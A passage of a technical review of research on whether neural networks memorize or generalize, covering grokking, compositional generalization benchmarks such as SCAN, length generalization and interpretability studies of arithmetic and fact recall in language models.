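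The theory's main gap is that it doesn't account for grokking without weight decay, which can happen. Power and colleagues used none in the run that took a million steps. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself has a bias toward efficient circuits, weaker than that of weight decay, which would explain why such runs take so long, but they did not test this.

### A race between memorizing and generalizing

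Efficiency explains which solution the network ends up with, but grokking also requires the network to memorize first. Song and Ye's *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* treats this as a race. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the division table for ten primes between 97 and 139. For each size, they measured how long the network took to reach 99% accuracy on the held-out half, and how long a network of that size took to memorize an equal amount of random data.

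Song and Ye found that the smallest networks failed to learn even the training examples, medium-sized ones generalized without a delay, and larger ones memorized first and generalized later.

A network can be large enough to store its training examples and still generalize without grokking. For the prime 113, the training answers amount to about 43,000 bits, so roughly 55,000 parameters should be enough to store them at the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured. Networks with a capacity well above the size of their training data still learned the rule first and generalized without a delay.

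Memorization speeds up sharply as networks grow, because the same data takes up a smaller share of their capacity. Generalization speeds up too, but less sharply at these sizes. Song and Ye fitted a formula to each:

epochs to memorize ≈ 2.94 × e^(15.5f)

epochs to generalize ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11)

Here p is the prime, P is the number of parameters and f is the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill. For the prime 113 the formulas give roughly these times:

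| Parameters | Share of capacity filled | Epochs to memorize | Epochs to generalize | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 37% | 880 | 170 | The rule comes first |
| 500,000 | 11% | 16 | 45 | The table comes first |

The network size at which the two measured times were equal closely tracked the size at which grokking began, though grokking typically began in networks with about 32% fewer parameters. The gap may arise because the two processes interfere with each other when a network trains on real arithmetic, which separate measurements cannot capture.

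The formulas also predict that, for a given prime, the table comes first only within a range of network sizes, because in very large networks memorization stops getting much faster while generalization continues to speed up. A larger prime means a larger table, which slows memorization and narrows the range. The range should disappear at a prime of about 168, with an uncertainty interval from 149 to 193. Above that, no size of network should grok consistently, which Song and Ye define as showing a delay in all ten training runs.

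They tested this on larger primes. As predicted, no network size they tried at 197 or 199 showed consistent grokking, meaning a delay in all ten runs. But they found five cases of it at 173, 181 and 191, so 168 is not an exact boundary. Grokking had become unreliable at 199 but had not stopped, since 30 of the 190 runs still had a delay. Song and Ye add that their formulas need new constants for each task and training setup.

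### Generalizing first and memorizing later

The order can also be reversed. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from Markov chains. A Markov chain moves among a set of states, ten in this case, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain has its own table of these probabilities. The researchers generated K tables at random, trained the transformers on sequences from those K chains, and then tested them on sequences from new chains.

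The network can predict by counting what happens in the sequence it is given, which works for any chain. It can also identify which of the K training chains produced the sequence and use that chain's table, stored in its weights. Gibson and colleagues call this second method memorization, although the network stores the chains' tables, not the sequences. This method needs less of the sequence to predict well, but it fails on new chains.

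Both methods have a crude version, which uses only how often each state occurs, and a better one, which uses pairs of neighbouring states. This gives four phases:

| | Frequencies of single states | Frequencies of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizing | Predict the states that have been common in the sequence | Predict the states that have followed the current one |
| Memorizing | Identify the chain from how common each state is | Identify the chain from which states follow which |

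In the sequence A B A C A B A, counting single states makes A the most likely next state, since it fills four of the seven places. Counting pairs makes B the most likely, because the sequence ends in A, and A has been followed by B twice and by C once.

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits behind these methods. To count pairs, the network uses an *induction head*, a circuit researchers had already found in language models. The first attention layer attaches a copy of the previous state to each state. The second finds the states whose attached copy matches the current state and averages them. In the example, the current state is A, so it finds B, C and B.

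The network identifies a chain from its pairs using what Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. The first layer turns each pair into a list of numbers. The second attention layer averages these lists over the whole sequence, producing a summary that distinguishes one chain from another. The last feed-forward layer combines the summary with the current state to produce the stored probabilities. When the researchers inserted the summary from one chain's sequence while the network was processing another chain's, the network predicted from the first chain's table.

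All the networks began by counting single states. What happened next depended on K, the number of chains:

- With fewer than about 94 chains, the network went on to memorize them and never formed an induction head.
- With between about 94 and 7,000, it formed an induction head and generalized to new chains. With further training, it switched to memorization and lost this ability.
- With more than about 7,000, it should continue to generalize however long it trains.

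The lower threshold comes from a race between memorizing the chains and forming an induction head. Forming an induction head takes about the same time however many chains there are, but memorization takes longer when there are more. Near the threshold, networks that differed only in their random starting weights either formed an induction head early or never did. Gibson and colleagues also shifted the threshold by changing the speed of each process. The threshold roughly doubled when they slowed the learning of the induction head, and rose about tenfold when they made memorization easier by telling the network which chain it was seeing. These interventions are much stronger evidence for a race than a correlation alone would be.

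The upper threshold seems to reflect a limit on what the network can store and retrieve. In a simplified version of the memorizing circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns summaries into probabilities lowered the threshold tenfold. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, and a second method of extrapolating gave about 5,000. The threshold can't be measured directly because, close to it, each halving of the remaining distance makes the period of generalization last about four times as long, so no experiment can run long enough to show whether that period ever ends.

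*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same temporary generalization in several settings besides Markov chains. Transformers memorized immediately when trained on few tasks, generalized for a time when trained on a moderate number, and often continued to generalize when trained on many.

Researchers disagree about why the ability disappears. Gibson and colleagues describe it as overfitting, in which the network replaces a general method with one that fits the training chains better. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) calls it underfitting. On this account, the network moves toward the memorizing solution throughout training, and a rough approximation of that solution happens to be close to the general one. Both accounts imply that longer training can make a network worse on new tasks. The separate circuits that Gibson and colleagues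 found fit the overfitting account more naturally, but they do not refute the underfitting account, which concerns what a network computes rather than which circuit computes it.

### Can a model be too big to generalize?

In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) drew the stronger conclusion that extra capacity can itself prevent generalization. They trained transformers on sums and differences of single digits, leaving out 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5, and then tested each withheld expression ten times. In a separate experiment, they trained networks of nearly the same sizes to recall 50 capital cities.

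| Parameters (arithmetic model) | Withheld arithmetic | Capital cities |
|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 100% |

When Barron and White trained networks on both tasks together, none of them got a withheld expression right.

This contrast rests on only four withheld expressions. The table also gives each network's best result from checks every 250 steps, and those checks included the withheld expressions, which inflates the score of any network that got them right at only some checks. The smallest network had not learned a general method for arithmetic. On problems with numbers up to 19, at least one of them above 9, it scored 0% on addition and 4.75% on subtraction. It could have got 5 + 7 right by interpolating between 5 + 6 = 11 and 5 + 8 = 13.

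The largest network also trained with a learning rate a thousand times lower than the others, which may explain its failure. The learning rate does not explain the difference between the two smallest networks, since both used the same one.

Barron and White's larger networks may have memorized because their training set was tiny, with only 196 expressions, rather than because large networks generally tend to memorize. Varma and colleagues point out that when a task has few possible inputs, a circuit that memorizes the complete table may be at least as efficient as one that computes a rule. Song and Ye's larger networks, trained on thousands of examples, also memorized first but later generalized.

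### From small tasks to web text

These experiments show that the same architecture can learn either a table or a rule. Gibson and colleagues changed the outcome by changing only the number of chains, and Song and Ye changed which solution came first by changing only the network's width. In Power and colleagues' division task, a network that had memorized went on to generalize after more training alone. We therefore cannot tell whether a language model recalls or computes a particular answer just from knowing that it is a transformer.

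The numerical thresholds depend on the task, the network and the training settings, so they do not carry over to language models trained on the web, which differ in all three. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied went through its data about 14,000 times before it had fully generalized, whereas a large language model typically sees most of its text once or a few times. Varma and colleagues say that grokking is sharp in modular arithmetic because there are no circuits in between one that memorizes and one that generalizes. Predicting text uses many circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and they differ in how quickly they form and how widely they apply. As Pearce and colleagues suggest, a large model may grok many things at different times, and its average loss could fall smoothly throughout.

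Some researchers have looked for delayed generalization in real language models. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) follows the language model OLMoE during training, comparing its performance on samples of its training text with its scores on tests of mathematics, coding, common sense and specialist knowledge. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) traces delayed gains in grammar, using pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. It also notes that some work on large models defines grokking by training loss alone, without held-out text, which makes the comparison with small networks loose.

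## Training experiments: withheld combinations, hidden rules and longer inputs

In the grokking experiments, researchers withheld random entries from a table, so the symbols in a withheld entry also appeared in many training entries. A stricter test withholds every case of one kind, such as all commands that combine a certain verb with other words, or all inputs above a certain length. Similarity to the training examples then helps less, but a network that has learned the underlying rule should still get them right.

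### A verb that training showed only alone

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple English commands that a network has to translate into actions. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. The dataset uses only 13 words and 6 actions. Lake and Baroni trained 180 versions of the recurrent network, which reads its input one word at a time and was then the leading design in machine translation. They split the commands between training and test in four ways.

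| Training commands | Test commands | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Those that take up to 22 actions | Those that take 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "turn left" alone, and commands built on other actions | Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "jump" alone, and commands built on other actions | Combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

The random split is easy. A network trained on only 4% of the commands (about 840) still got about 93% of the rest right.

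The gap between "turn left" and "jump" comes from the training outputs. The action LTURN also occurs in the translations of "walk left" and many other commands, so the training data shows how it combines with other actions. JUMP occurs only as the translation of "jump". Lake and Baroni measured the similarity between the network's internal representations of commands, on a scale where 1 means identical. The closest training command to "run" was "look", at 0.73, while the closest to "jump" scored only 0.15. The network therefore did not apply what it had learned about "run twice" to "jump twice".

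Lake and Baroni concede that the training data gave the network little reason to treat jumping as the same sort of action as walking. So they added some combinations with "jump" to it. Accuracy on the remaining combinations rose to 38.3% with 8 examples, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A learner with the rule "X twice means do X, then do X again" would not need so many examples.

Even with "turn left", where they succeeded, the networks did not seem to be following a rule. One typical network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

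*CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019) improved on earlier results with convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together. *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021) added a learned dictionary for translating single words, and most versions of this method reached 99% on the "jump" split in at least one run. By then several specialized methods had solved that split, but conventional networks still did poorly on it.

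### Practice on invented languages

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) kept a standard transformer, with about 1.4 million parameters, and changed how it was trained. They trained it on 100,000 episodes, each with its own small invented language. In each episode, the network receives 14 example translations and has to translate new phrases. In one language, "dax" means RED and "lug" means BLUE. The word "fep" triples the word before it, so "dax fep" is RED RED RED. The word "kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" is BLUE RED. The meanings change between episodes, so the network cannot rely on stored meanings and has to work them out from the examples. Lake and Baroni call this method *meta-learning for compositionality*.

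Lake and Baroni gave the same kind of task to 25 people, whose answers followed the rules 80.7% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the most successful network. They also applied the method to SCAN, changing the meanings of the words between episodes. An ordinary transformer got 99.27% of the "jump" combinations wrong, while the network trained by the new method got only 0.22% wrong. However, that network got every test command wrong when the output had to be longer than in training, and it failed completely on new sentence structures in another benchmark. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new episode resembles the practice episodes, and should not be expected to work otherwise.

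The paper presented these results as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, but critics disagreed. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) points out that Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could combine parts systematically. A method that reliably trained networks to do so would count against them, but the 2025 paper finds this one unreliable because the trained model still fails on several examples. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) adds that the network's weights never change in response to a new language, which makes the method more limited than most forms of meta-learning.

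The most detailed retest is by Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*. Their copy of the transformer scored 95.2% on new phrases in 200 new languages. But 178 of those languages used a combination of rule types that had appeared in training, so the test mostly required attaching new words to familiar structures.

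Willkomm and colleagues then taught the network two function words in the same language, f and g. The word f reversed the order of its two sides, and g kept it. The examples showed f and g together in both orders, and the network reproduced all of them. In one arrangement, the researchers asked for phrases that used f, then g, then f again. The network got none right, and 80.5% of its answers would have been correct if all three function words had been f. When the researchers split the same phrases into an inner and an outer part and asked about each separately, the network got both parts right 98.8% of the time.

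This failure is more informative than the failures on long outputs, because the phrase lengths and types of rule were all within the training range. Lake and Baroni's caveat therefore does not apply. However, the networks were very small, and nobody has tested how well people do on these phrases.

*Compositional-ARC* (2025) applied the method to puzzles in which shapes on a grid are moved or changed. According to Willkomm and colleagues, the network's accuracy on three-step changes fell from 87% to 21% when training left out the demonstrations of two-step changes. The network apparently needed examples of combining steps as well as of each step alone.

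### Multiplication from familiar fragments

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, asked whether large language models apply procedures such as long multiplication or only piece together fragments of their training data. GPT-4, then the leading model, multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. Dziri and colleagues trained its predecessor, GPT-3, further on about 1.8 million products. It became nearly perfect on new products of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it to write out every step. They also continued training for 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, to see whether the model would grok multiplication, but it did not.

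To look for fragments, they represented each calculation as a graph of steps. For 7 × 49, the steps are

7 × 9 = 63, write 3 and carry 6; 7 × 4 = 28, add 6 to get 34; answer 343.

The calculation of 7 × 59 starts with the same fragment. For every step in a test problem, Dziri and colleagues counted how often the step, together with everything that led up to it, had occurred in the training data. The counts were much higher for problems that the model got right. The researchers concluded that the model matched fragments of calculations it had seen and had not learned a general procedure.

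The count alone is weak evidence for that conclusion, because it is a correlation and a person who multiplies by the schoolbook method also reuses 7 × 9 = 63. The researchers also had no access to the model's internal activity. Stronger evidence comes from products of four-digit and two-digit numbers, a size missing from the training data, where 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the steps. The model must have got at least part of those answers by some means other than the steps it wrote. These results describe GPT-3 and GPT-4 as they were in 2023, and the failed attempt to produce grokking covers only one task and one training budget.

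### Joining two stored facts

To complete the sentence "Barack's wife was born in", a model can join two facts, that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied this kind of two-step question in an invented world of 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each. They included all 40,000 facts individually in the training data but left 5% of them out of its two-step questions.

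An eight-layer transformer fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point it correctly answered at most 9.2% of new two-step questions about the ordinary facts. After roughly fifty times as many steps it answered nearly all of them correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking. It still scored zero on two-step questions about the set-aside facts after two million steps.

Wang and colleagues found the reason by replacing parts of the network's internal activity with activity from a different question and checking whether the answer changed. The lower layers look up the first fact and pass on its result, here "Michelle". The upper layers then look up Michelle's year of birth. Each layer has its own weights, so the network needs a second copy of that fact in the upper layers. Training encourages the network to store this copy only if some training question uses the fact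 as its second step, and no training question used the set-aside facts that way. On the failed questions, the lower layers still found the right intermediate entity, but the upper layers lacked the second fact.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues made the first four layers and the last four share the same weights, so that a single copy of each fact could be used in both steps. The network then learned to answer questions about the set-aside facts, though much more slowly than it learned to answer the ordinary ones.

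They also trained a transformer to compare two entities, for example by age. This task too uses two facts, but the network can look both up at the same time in the same lower layers, so it needs only one copy of each. After grokking, the network correctly compared entities using set-aside facts. Generalization therefore depended on which layers had to store the facts.

The experiments also help show when a network learns a rule instead of memorizing a table. Suppose there are N single facts and r two-step training questions for each. A network that memorizes everything stores (1 + r)N items, while one that joins facts stores at most two copies of each fact, or 2N items. With r = 9, memorizing takes 10N items and joining takes at most 2N, and doubling N doesn't change the ratio. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that raising r made the network generalize sooner, while adding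 more entities at the same r made no difference. In modular addition, however, Varma and colleagues found that adding examples was enough to shift the network towards the rule.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) disputes part of this account. Wang and colleagues think that before grokking, the network mostly memorizes whole two-step questions. The later paper studied transformers with shared weights and finds that they follow the same reasoning path on familiar kinds of question before and after grokking, and that grokking connects memorized facts to this path. It also finds that grokking and the generalizing circuit can each occur without the other. A late jump in accuracy therefore does not prove that a network has learned to join facts in general.

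### When more data and larger networks help

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that standard networks with no special design learned to handle new combinations when the researchers used more data and larger networks. This held for several ways of presenting the tasks, provided the training data covered enough of the possible tasks. When a network succeeded, the researchers could identify the separate parts of the task from just a weighted sum of its internal activity.

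The variety of combinations in the training data seems to matter more than the amount of data. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the two separately for networks that recognize images. The networks generalized compositionally when trained on more varied combinations, but not when trained on more pictures of the same ones. The added variety also led the networks to represent an image as a sum of separate contributions, such as one for colour and one for shape. Uselis and colleagues prove that a network with this structure can generalize perfectly from a few combinations. Two widely used pretrained image models, DINO and CLIP, performed above chance on such tests but far from perfectly.

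This also explains why scale did not help in Wang and colleagues' two-step task. They tried larger transformers and more entities, but the set-aside facts still never appeared as a second step in training.

### A rule entry that training never shows

A network can sometimes learn information that is missing from its training answers if the training data shows the consequences of that information. In a variant of the comparison task, Wang and colleagues withheld the attribute values of some entities and supplied only a sample of comparisons between them and other entities. The transformer inferred most of the missing values and got 99.3% of the test comparisons right.

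Gray tested this possibility on a problem where prediction from similarity provably fails. The data came from a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all change at once by a fixed rule. Here, each cell's new value is the parity of its current value and its two neighbours' values, with the ends of the row joined to form a ring. The rule therefore has eight entries, one for each three-bit pattern. Gray hid one entry by ignoring the network's error wherever that pattern occurred, so the network was never trained on the right answer for it.

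A wrong answer for the hidden entry still causes errors later. Suppose the hidden pattern is 111 and the row has seven cells.

| Step | If the network outputs 1 for 111 (right) | If it outputs 0 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0011100 | 0011100 |
| 1 | 0101010 | 0100010 |
| 2 | 1101011 | 1110111 |

At step 1 only the middle cell differs, and training does not penalize that difference. At step 2 all three middle cells are wrong, and training penalizes those errors. Gray used an equation solver to check that, in the real data with 101 cells per row, two steps always contained enough information to determine the hidden outputs and one step never did.

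The proof that similarity fails extends the argument for three-bit parity to strings of any length. Suppose a training pattern that differs from the hidden one in d bits gets a vote of weight rᵈ, where r is between 0 and 1. Patterns at an odd distance vote for the wrong answer and patterns at an even distance for the right one. For strings of n bits, the votes for the right answer minus the votes for the wrong one add up to

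(1 − r)ⁿ − 1,

which is always negative. With n = 3 and r = 0.5 the total is −0.875. Gray proves the same for several standard methods, including Gaussian processes, and for decision trees, which sort inputs by one bit at a time. The result also applies to the network's own representation of the three bits before its first layer, as long as the comparison stays at one place in the row.

Gray trained two-layer transformers to predict four steps in a row, with ten runs for each hidden pattern, and counted a run as successful if it got at least 70% of the hidden outputs right. After 50 passes through the data, 8 of 80 runs had succeeded, all on two of the eight patterns. Gray then trained for 220 passes on the six patterns that had failed, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. All ten runs succeeded for each of four patterns. For the other two, only three and four runs succeeded, because many networks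 learned a different rule that also fitted the training data.

The course of training makes it unlikely that the networks passed this test by luck, even though a hidden entry has only two possible values. At first they gave the wrong answer almost every time, as expected if they relied on similarity. They switched to the right answer only after they got about 85% of the visible outputs right, presumably because their other errors had obscured the evidence until then. Gray also examined two networks with perfect accuracy and found that their outputs matched XOR exactly. The answer could not be read from the activity after the first layer but was fully readable after the second.

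To find out which part of the training mattered, Gray used a wider rule with five cells and 32 patterns, eight of them hidden.

| Training method | Successful runs | Average accuracy on hidden patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps, with probabilities passed from step to step | 10 of 10 | 96.7% |
| Four steps, with probabilities rounded to 0 or 1 | 1 of 10 | 65.5% |
| One step | 0 of 10 | 63.1% |

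Always guessing the most common hidden output would score 62.5%, so networks trained on one step learned almost nothing about the hidden patterns. When a network passes on a probability such as 0.6, the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in that probability would affect the errors at later steps. Rounding the probability makes this signal much cruder but does not remove it entirely, since networks trained with rounding recovered some hidden entries of another three-cell rule, including ones that a vote among the three nearest patterns gets wrong. The proof about similarity does not cover the wider rule in the table, so the clearest evidence for the mechanism and the strictest test of interpolation come from different rules.

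Gray's other benchmark uses more ordinary training. The network receives five whole numbers, a, b, c, d and u, and has to find two operations such that

(a op₁ b) op₂ c = d,

then apply the second operation to u. For example, with a = 12, b = 10, c = 1 and d = 7, XOR followed by OR fits. In binary, 12 XOR 10 is 6, and 6 OR 1 is 7. If u is 8, the final result is 6 OR 8, which is 14. There are seven operations and so 49 ordered pairs, and Gray withheld one pair at a time. The transformer got between 9.2% and 73.2% of the problems with the withheld pair right, with an average of 41.8%. The best similarity method averaged 4.3%. In four pairs that Gray studied closely, accuracy fell sharply when the network had to name the operations without writing the intermediate results.

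Here the network had been trained on both operations in other pairs, so the task tests whether it can recombine known parts. A program that first learned a table for each operation from the training data, then tried every pair, scored over 99% on the seven pairs for which Gray lists its results. The transformer therefore did not use much of the available information.

Gray concludes only that transformers can learn an entry of a rule without seeing it in training, even when similarity points to the wrong answer, and that their design therefore does not limit them to interpolation. The experiments do not show that large language models do this when they train on ordinary text, where the consequences of a hidden rule are much noisier. The proof also does not exclude every kind of pattern matching, because swapping parts that behaved alike in training, as Chang and colleagues describe, can also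 give the right answer for 111.

### Longer inputs

Length generalization is success on inputs longer than any in training. Delétang and colleagues tested it in 2022 with tasks from the Chomsky hierarchy, which sorts formal languages by the kind of memory needed to process them. Finding the parity of a string takes one bit of memory regardless of its length, while reversing a string requires storing all of it. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027) reports that transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, still fail such tests at lengths from 41 to 500 after training on strings of up to 40 symbols, even when the task is as simple as writing a string twice. One transformer reversed strings of 40 symbols without error but did no better than chance by length 50.

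Networks fail on longer sequences partly because they learn from training when to stop. Willkomm and colleagues trained networks on outputs of at most eight symbols. When given the first eight symbols of a longer answer, the networks ended it there with a probability of at least 98%. When Lake and Baroni prevented networks from stopping too early on SCAN, the best network's accuracy on long outputs rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, but many errors remained that were not caused by early stopping.

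He and Wu attribute the failure to how a network tracks its position in the input. Suppose a network reverses a string by storing each symbol under its position number. If its training strings had at most 40 symbols, its training doesn't determine what it does at position 41. He and Wu point out that for any such network, there is another that behaves identically on all the training strings and differently on some longer one. A safer method uses a counter that goes up by one for each symbol read and down by one for each symbol written. At each writing step, it retrieves the symbol stored when the counter last had its current value. The procedure checks only whether two values are equal, not how large they are. For strings of zeros and ones, only eight different situations can arise, and all eight occur in strings of length two.

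Transformers need some position encoding, a set of numbers that marks where each token stands, and its design can make long inputs look more familiar. He and Wu cite transformers that mark positions with four dials, which return to their starting points every 5, 7, 11 and 13 positions. At position 41 the dials read 1, 6, 8 and 2, and each of these readings also occurs in short strings. All four dials return to their starting points together only after

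5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005

positions, and these transformers copied strings of up to 5,005 symbols.

He and Wu built a memory out of such cycles and trained only the part of the system that controls it. They trained it on strings of at most five symbols, then added larger cycles, and the system reversed a string of a million symbols without error. The result shows that a system with the right memory can learn a rule for any length from a few short examples. But the researchers designed the memory, so the result does not show that an ordinary transformer would find this solution.

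The format of a problem can also make length matter less. If a model writes a sum from left to right, its first digit may depend on a carry that starts at the far right. If it writes the last digit first, each step needs only two digits and one carry, however long the numbers are. The model still has to find the right two digits, and giving digits in the same column the same label makes that easier. Showing every step is not enough by itself, since GPT-3 still failed on larger multiplications after Dziri and colleagues trained it to do so.

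Unfamiliar positions explain only part of why networks fail on longer inputs. In Willkomm and colleagues' tests, the transformer's accuracy on new phrases fell from 98.4% for two words to 64.5% for eight, the longest length in its training data. It then dropped to 16.3% for nine words and below 1% for ten. Long phrases were rare in training and usually required combining more rules, so a network can start to fail well before inputs exceed the lengths it was trained on.

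## Inside language models: the circuits behind arithmetic and facts

A right answer alone is weak evidence of how a large language model produced it. Researchers can get better evidence by recording the numbers the network computes while it answers a question, changing some of them, and seeing whether the answer changes. They have done this in most detail for simple facts and short sums that a model answers without writing out any steps.

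### Finding a circuit and testing it

The basic technique is activation patching. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, applied it to the language model Llama3-8B with prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They first ran the model on a different prompt, for example "21 + 17 =", and saved its activity. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =" and replaced the output of one component with the saved output. A component here is a feed-forward layer or an attention head, one of several parallel parts of an attention layer. If the component matters, the model becomes less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38. They scored the effect as

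E = ½ × [(P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158)],

where P is a probability before the replacement and P* the probability after it. Suppose the probability of 158 falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and that of 38 rises from 0.01 to 0.03. Then E is ½ × (2 + 1) = 1.5. A component that plays no part in the subtraction scores about zero.

The components with high scores form a candidate circuit. To check that nothing important is missing, Nikankin and colleagues left the circuit unchanged and replaced the activity of every other component with its average over many arithmetic prompts. The share of the model's performance that remains is called the circuit's *faithfulness*, and it was 0.96 across the four basic operations. In this circuit, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt, and feed-forward layers in the second half of the model produce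 the answer.

Testing single neurons (the units inside feed-forward layers) this way takes much longer, because even GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, has over 440,000 of them. Attribution patching estimates all their effects together from the slope of the model's output:

effect ≈ (activity on the other prompt − activity on the original prompt) × ∂m/∂a,

where a is the neuron's activity and m a score for the answer. The estimate assumes that m changes in a straight line as a changes. Since that is often only roughly true, careful studies repeat the test with real replacements for the neurons that rank highest.

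Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a different method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a substitute for its feed-forward layers made of 30 million *features*, which are units that often respond to one recognizable concept. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others and drew the result as an attribution graph. Because the graph describes the substitute, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the same features' activity in the real model.

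A successful intervention proves that a component affects the answer on the prompts tested, but not what the component computes or whether the model uses it on other prompts. Nikankin and colleagues used only prompts that the model answered correctly, so their figure of 0.96 applies only to those prompts. They also took their replacement values from arithmetic prompts, so the circuit may leave out the components that recognize a prompt as arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist and make no claim about how common those mechanisms are.

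### Feed-forward layers as memories

Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, point out that such a layer computes

output = Σ max(0, x·kᵢ) vᵢ, summed over all its neurons i,

where x is the activity that enters the layer at one position in the text. The *key* kᵢ consists of the weights into neuron i and determines how strongly the neuron responds. The *value* vᵢ consists of the weights out of it and determines what the neuron adds to the output. In their illustration, one key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value favours "while" as the next word.

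The lookup table for three-bit parity, with one ReLU unit for each stored pattern, has the same form. Whether a layer in a language model is also a lookup table depends on how narrowly its keys respond. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and showed annotators the 25 training passages that triggered each key most strongly. They found at least one recurring pattern for every sampled key, and 3.6 on average, so the typical key responds to a kind of text rather than a single passage. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface patterns, such as passages that end in "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers responded more often to topics, such as television shows.

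Single neurons also predict the next token poorly on their own. Geva and colleagues checked how often a value's top-ranked token matched the token following the passage that most strongly activated its key. In the upper layers the rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still low. A typical passage activated 10% to 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. The layer adds up hundreds of partial matches, which is closer to a kernel machine's weighted sum than to a dictionary that returns one entry.

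These neurons are still useful for interpretation. Sparse autoencoders are extra networks that researchers train to split a model's activity into recognizable parts, called features. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the neurons with these features and finds the features only slightly easier to interpret.

### Why looking up a fact may have no steps

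In *Fact Finding* (2023), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to work out how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. The team narrowed the lookup to five feed-forward layers with about 50,000 neurons but could not explain how those layers turn a name into a sport. It argued that a full explanation of this kind may not exist.

A pure memorization task is one where the facts a model has already seen don't help with a new one, beyond showing which answers are common. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers doesn't help a model name Donovan Mitchell's team. Some features of an input are general, such as "the first name is George", and others pick out one example, such as "this is Michael Jordan". If a general feature available before the lookup helped with the answer, a model could use it to make good guesses about new names, and the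 task would not be pure memorization. Each intermediate value in the network must therefore be either a general feature that is irrelevant to the answer or an arbitrary mixture of specific ones. A neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and other numbers for other people. An exact description of the neuron as a list of these numbers would itself be a lookup table.

When a task has a general pattern, a neuron's behavior can have a shorter description than a full list of its outputs. For example, a neuron in an image network may respond to vertical edges on the left side of a picture, and that description explains all of its outputs.

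The conclusion follows almost directly from the definition, so the main question is how many real facts fit it. Even the athletes don't fit perfectly, because the last part of a name predicts the sport somewhat better than chance. The team calls such tasks "memorisation with rules of thumb". English plurals are another example, because adding "s" usually works but a learner has to memorize "children". Pure lookup has no meaningful steps to find, but failing to find any doesn't show that a model looked the answer up, because the researchers may have missed them. Finding a meaningful step is good evidence that the model did more than look up the whole answer.

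### Joining two facts

Lindsey and colleagues found an intermediate step when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". This suggests that the model combined separate facts rather than simply recalling a stored answer.

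The researchers tested this by intervening in the model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model no longer answered with a capital. They also replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A stored answer to the Dallas question could not produce this result, since nothing in the prompt refers to California.

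The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model both composed two memorized facts and used a shortcut, a learned correlation between the city and the answer. The example does not show how far the ability to compose facts extends. Wang and colleagues' transformers could combine facts in a similar way, but only if the second fact had served as a second step during training.

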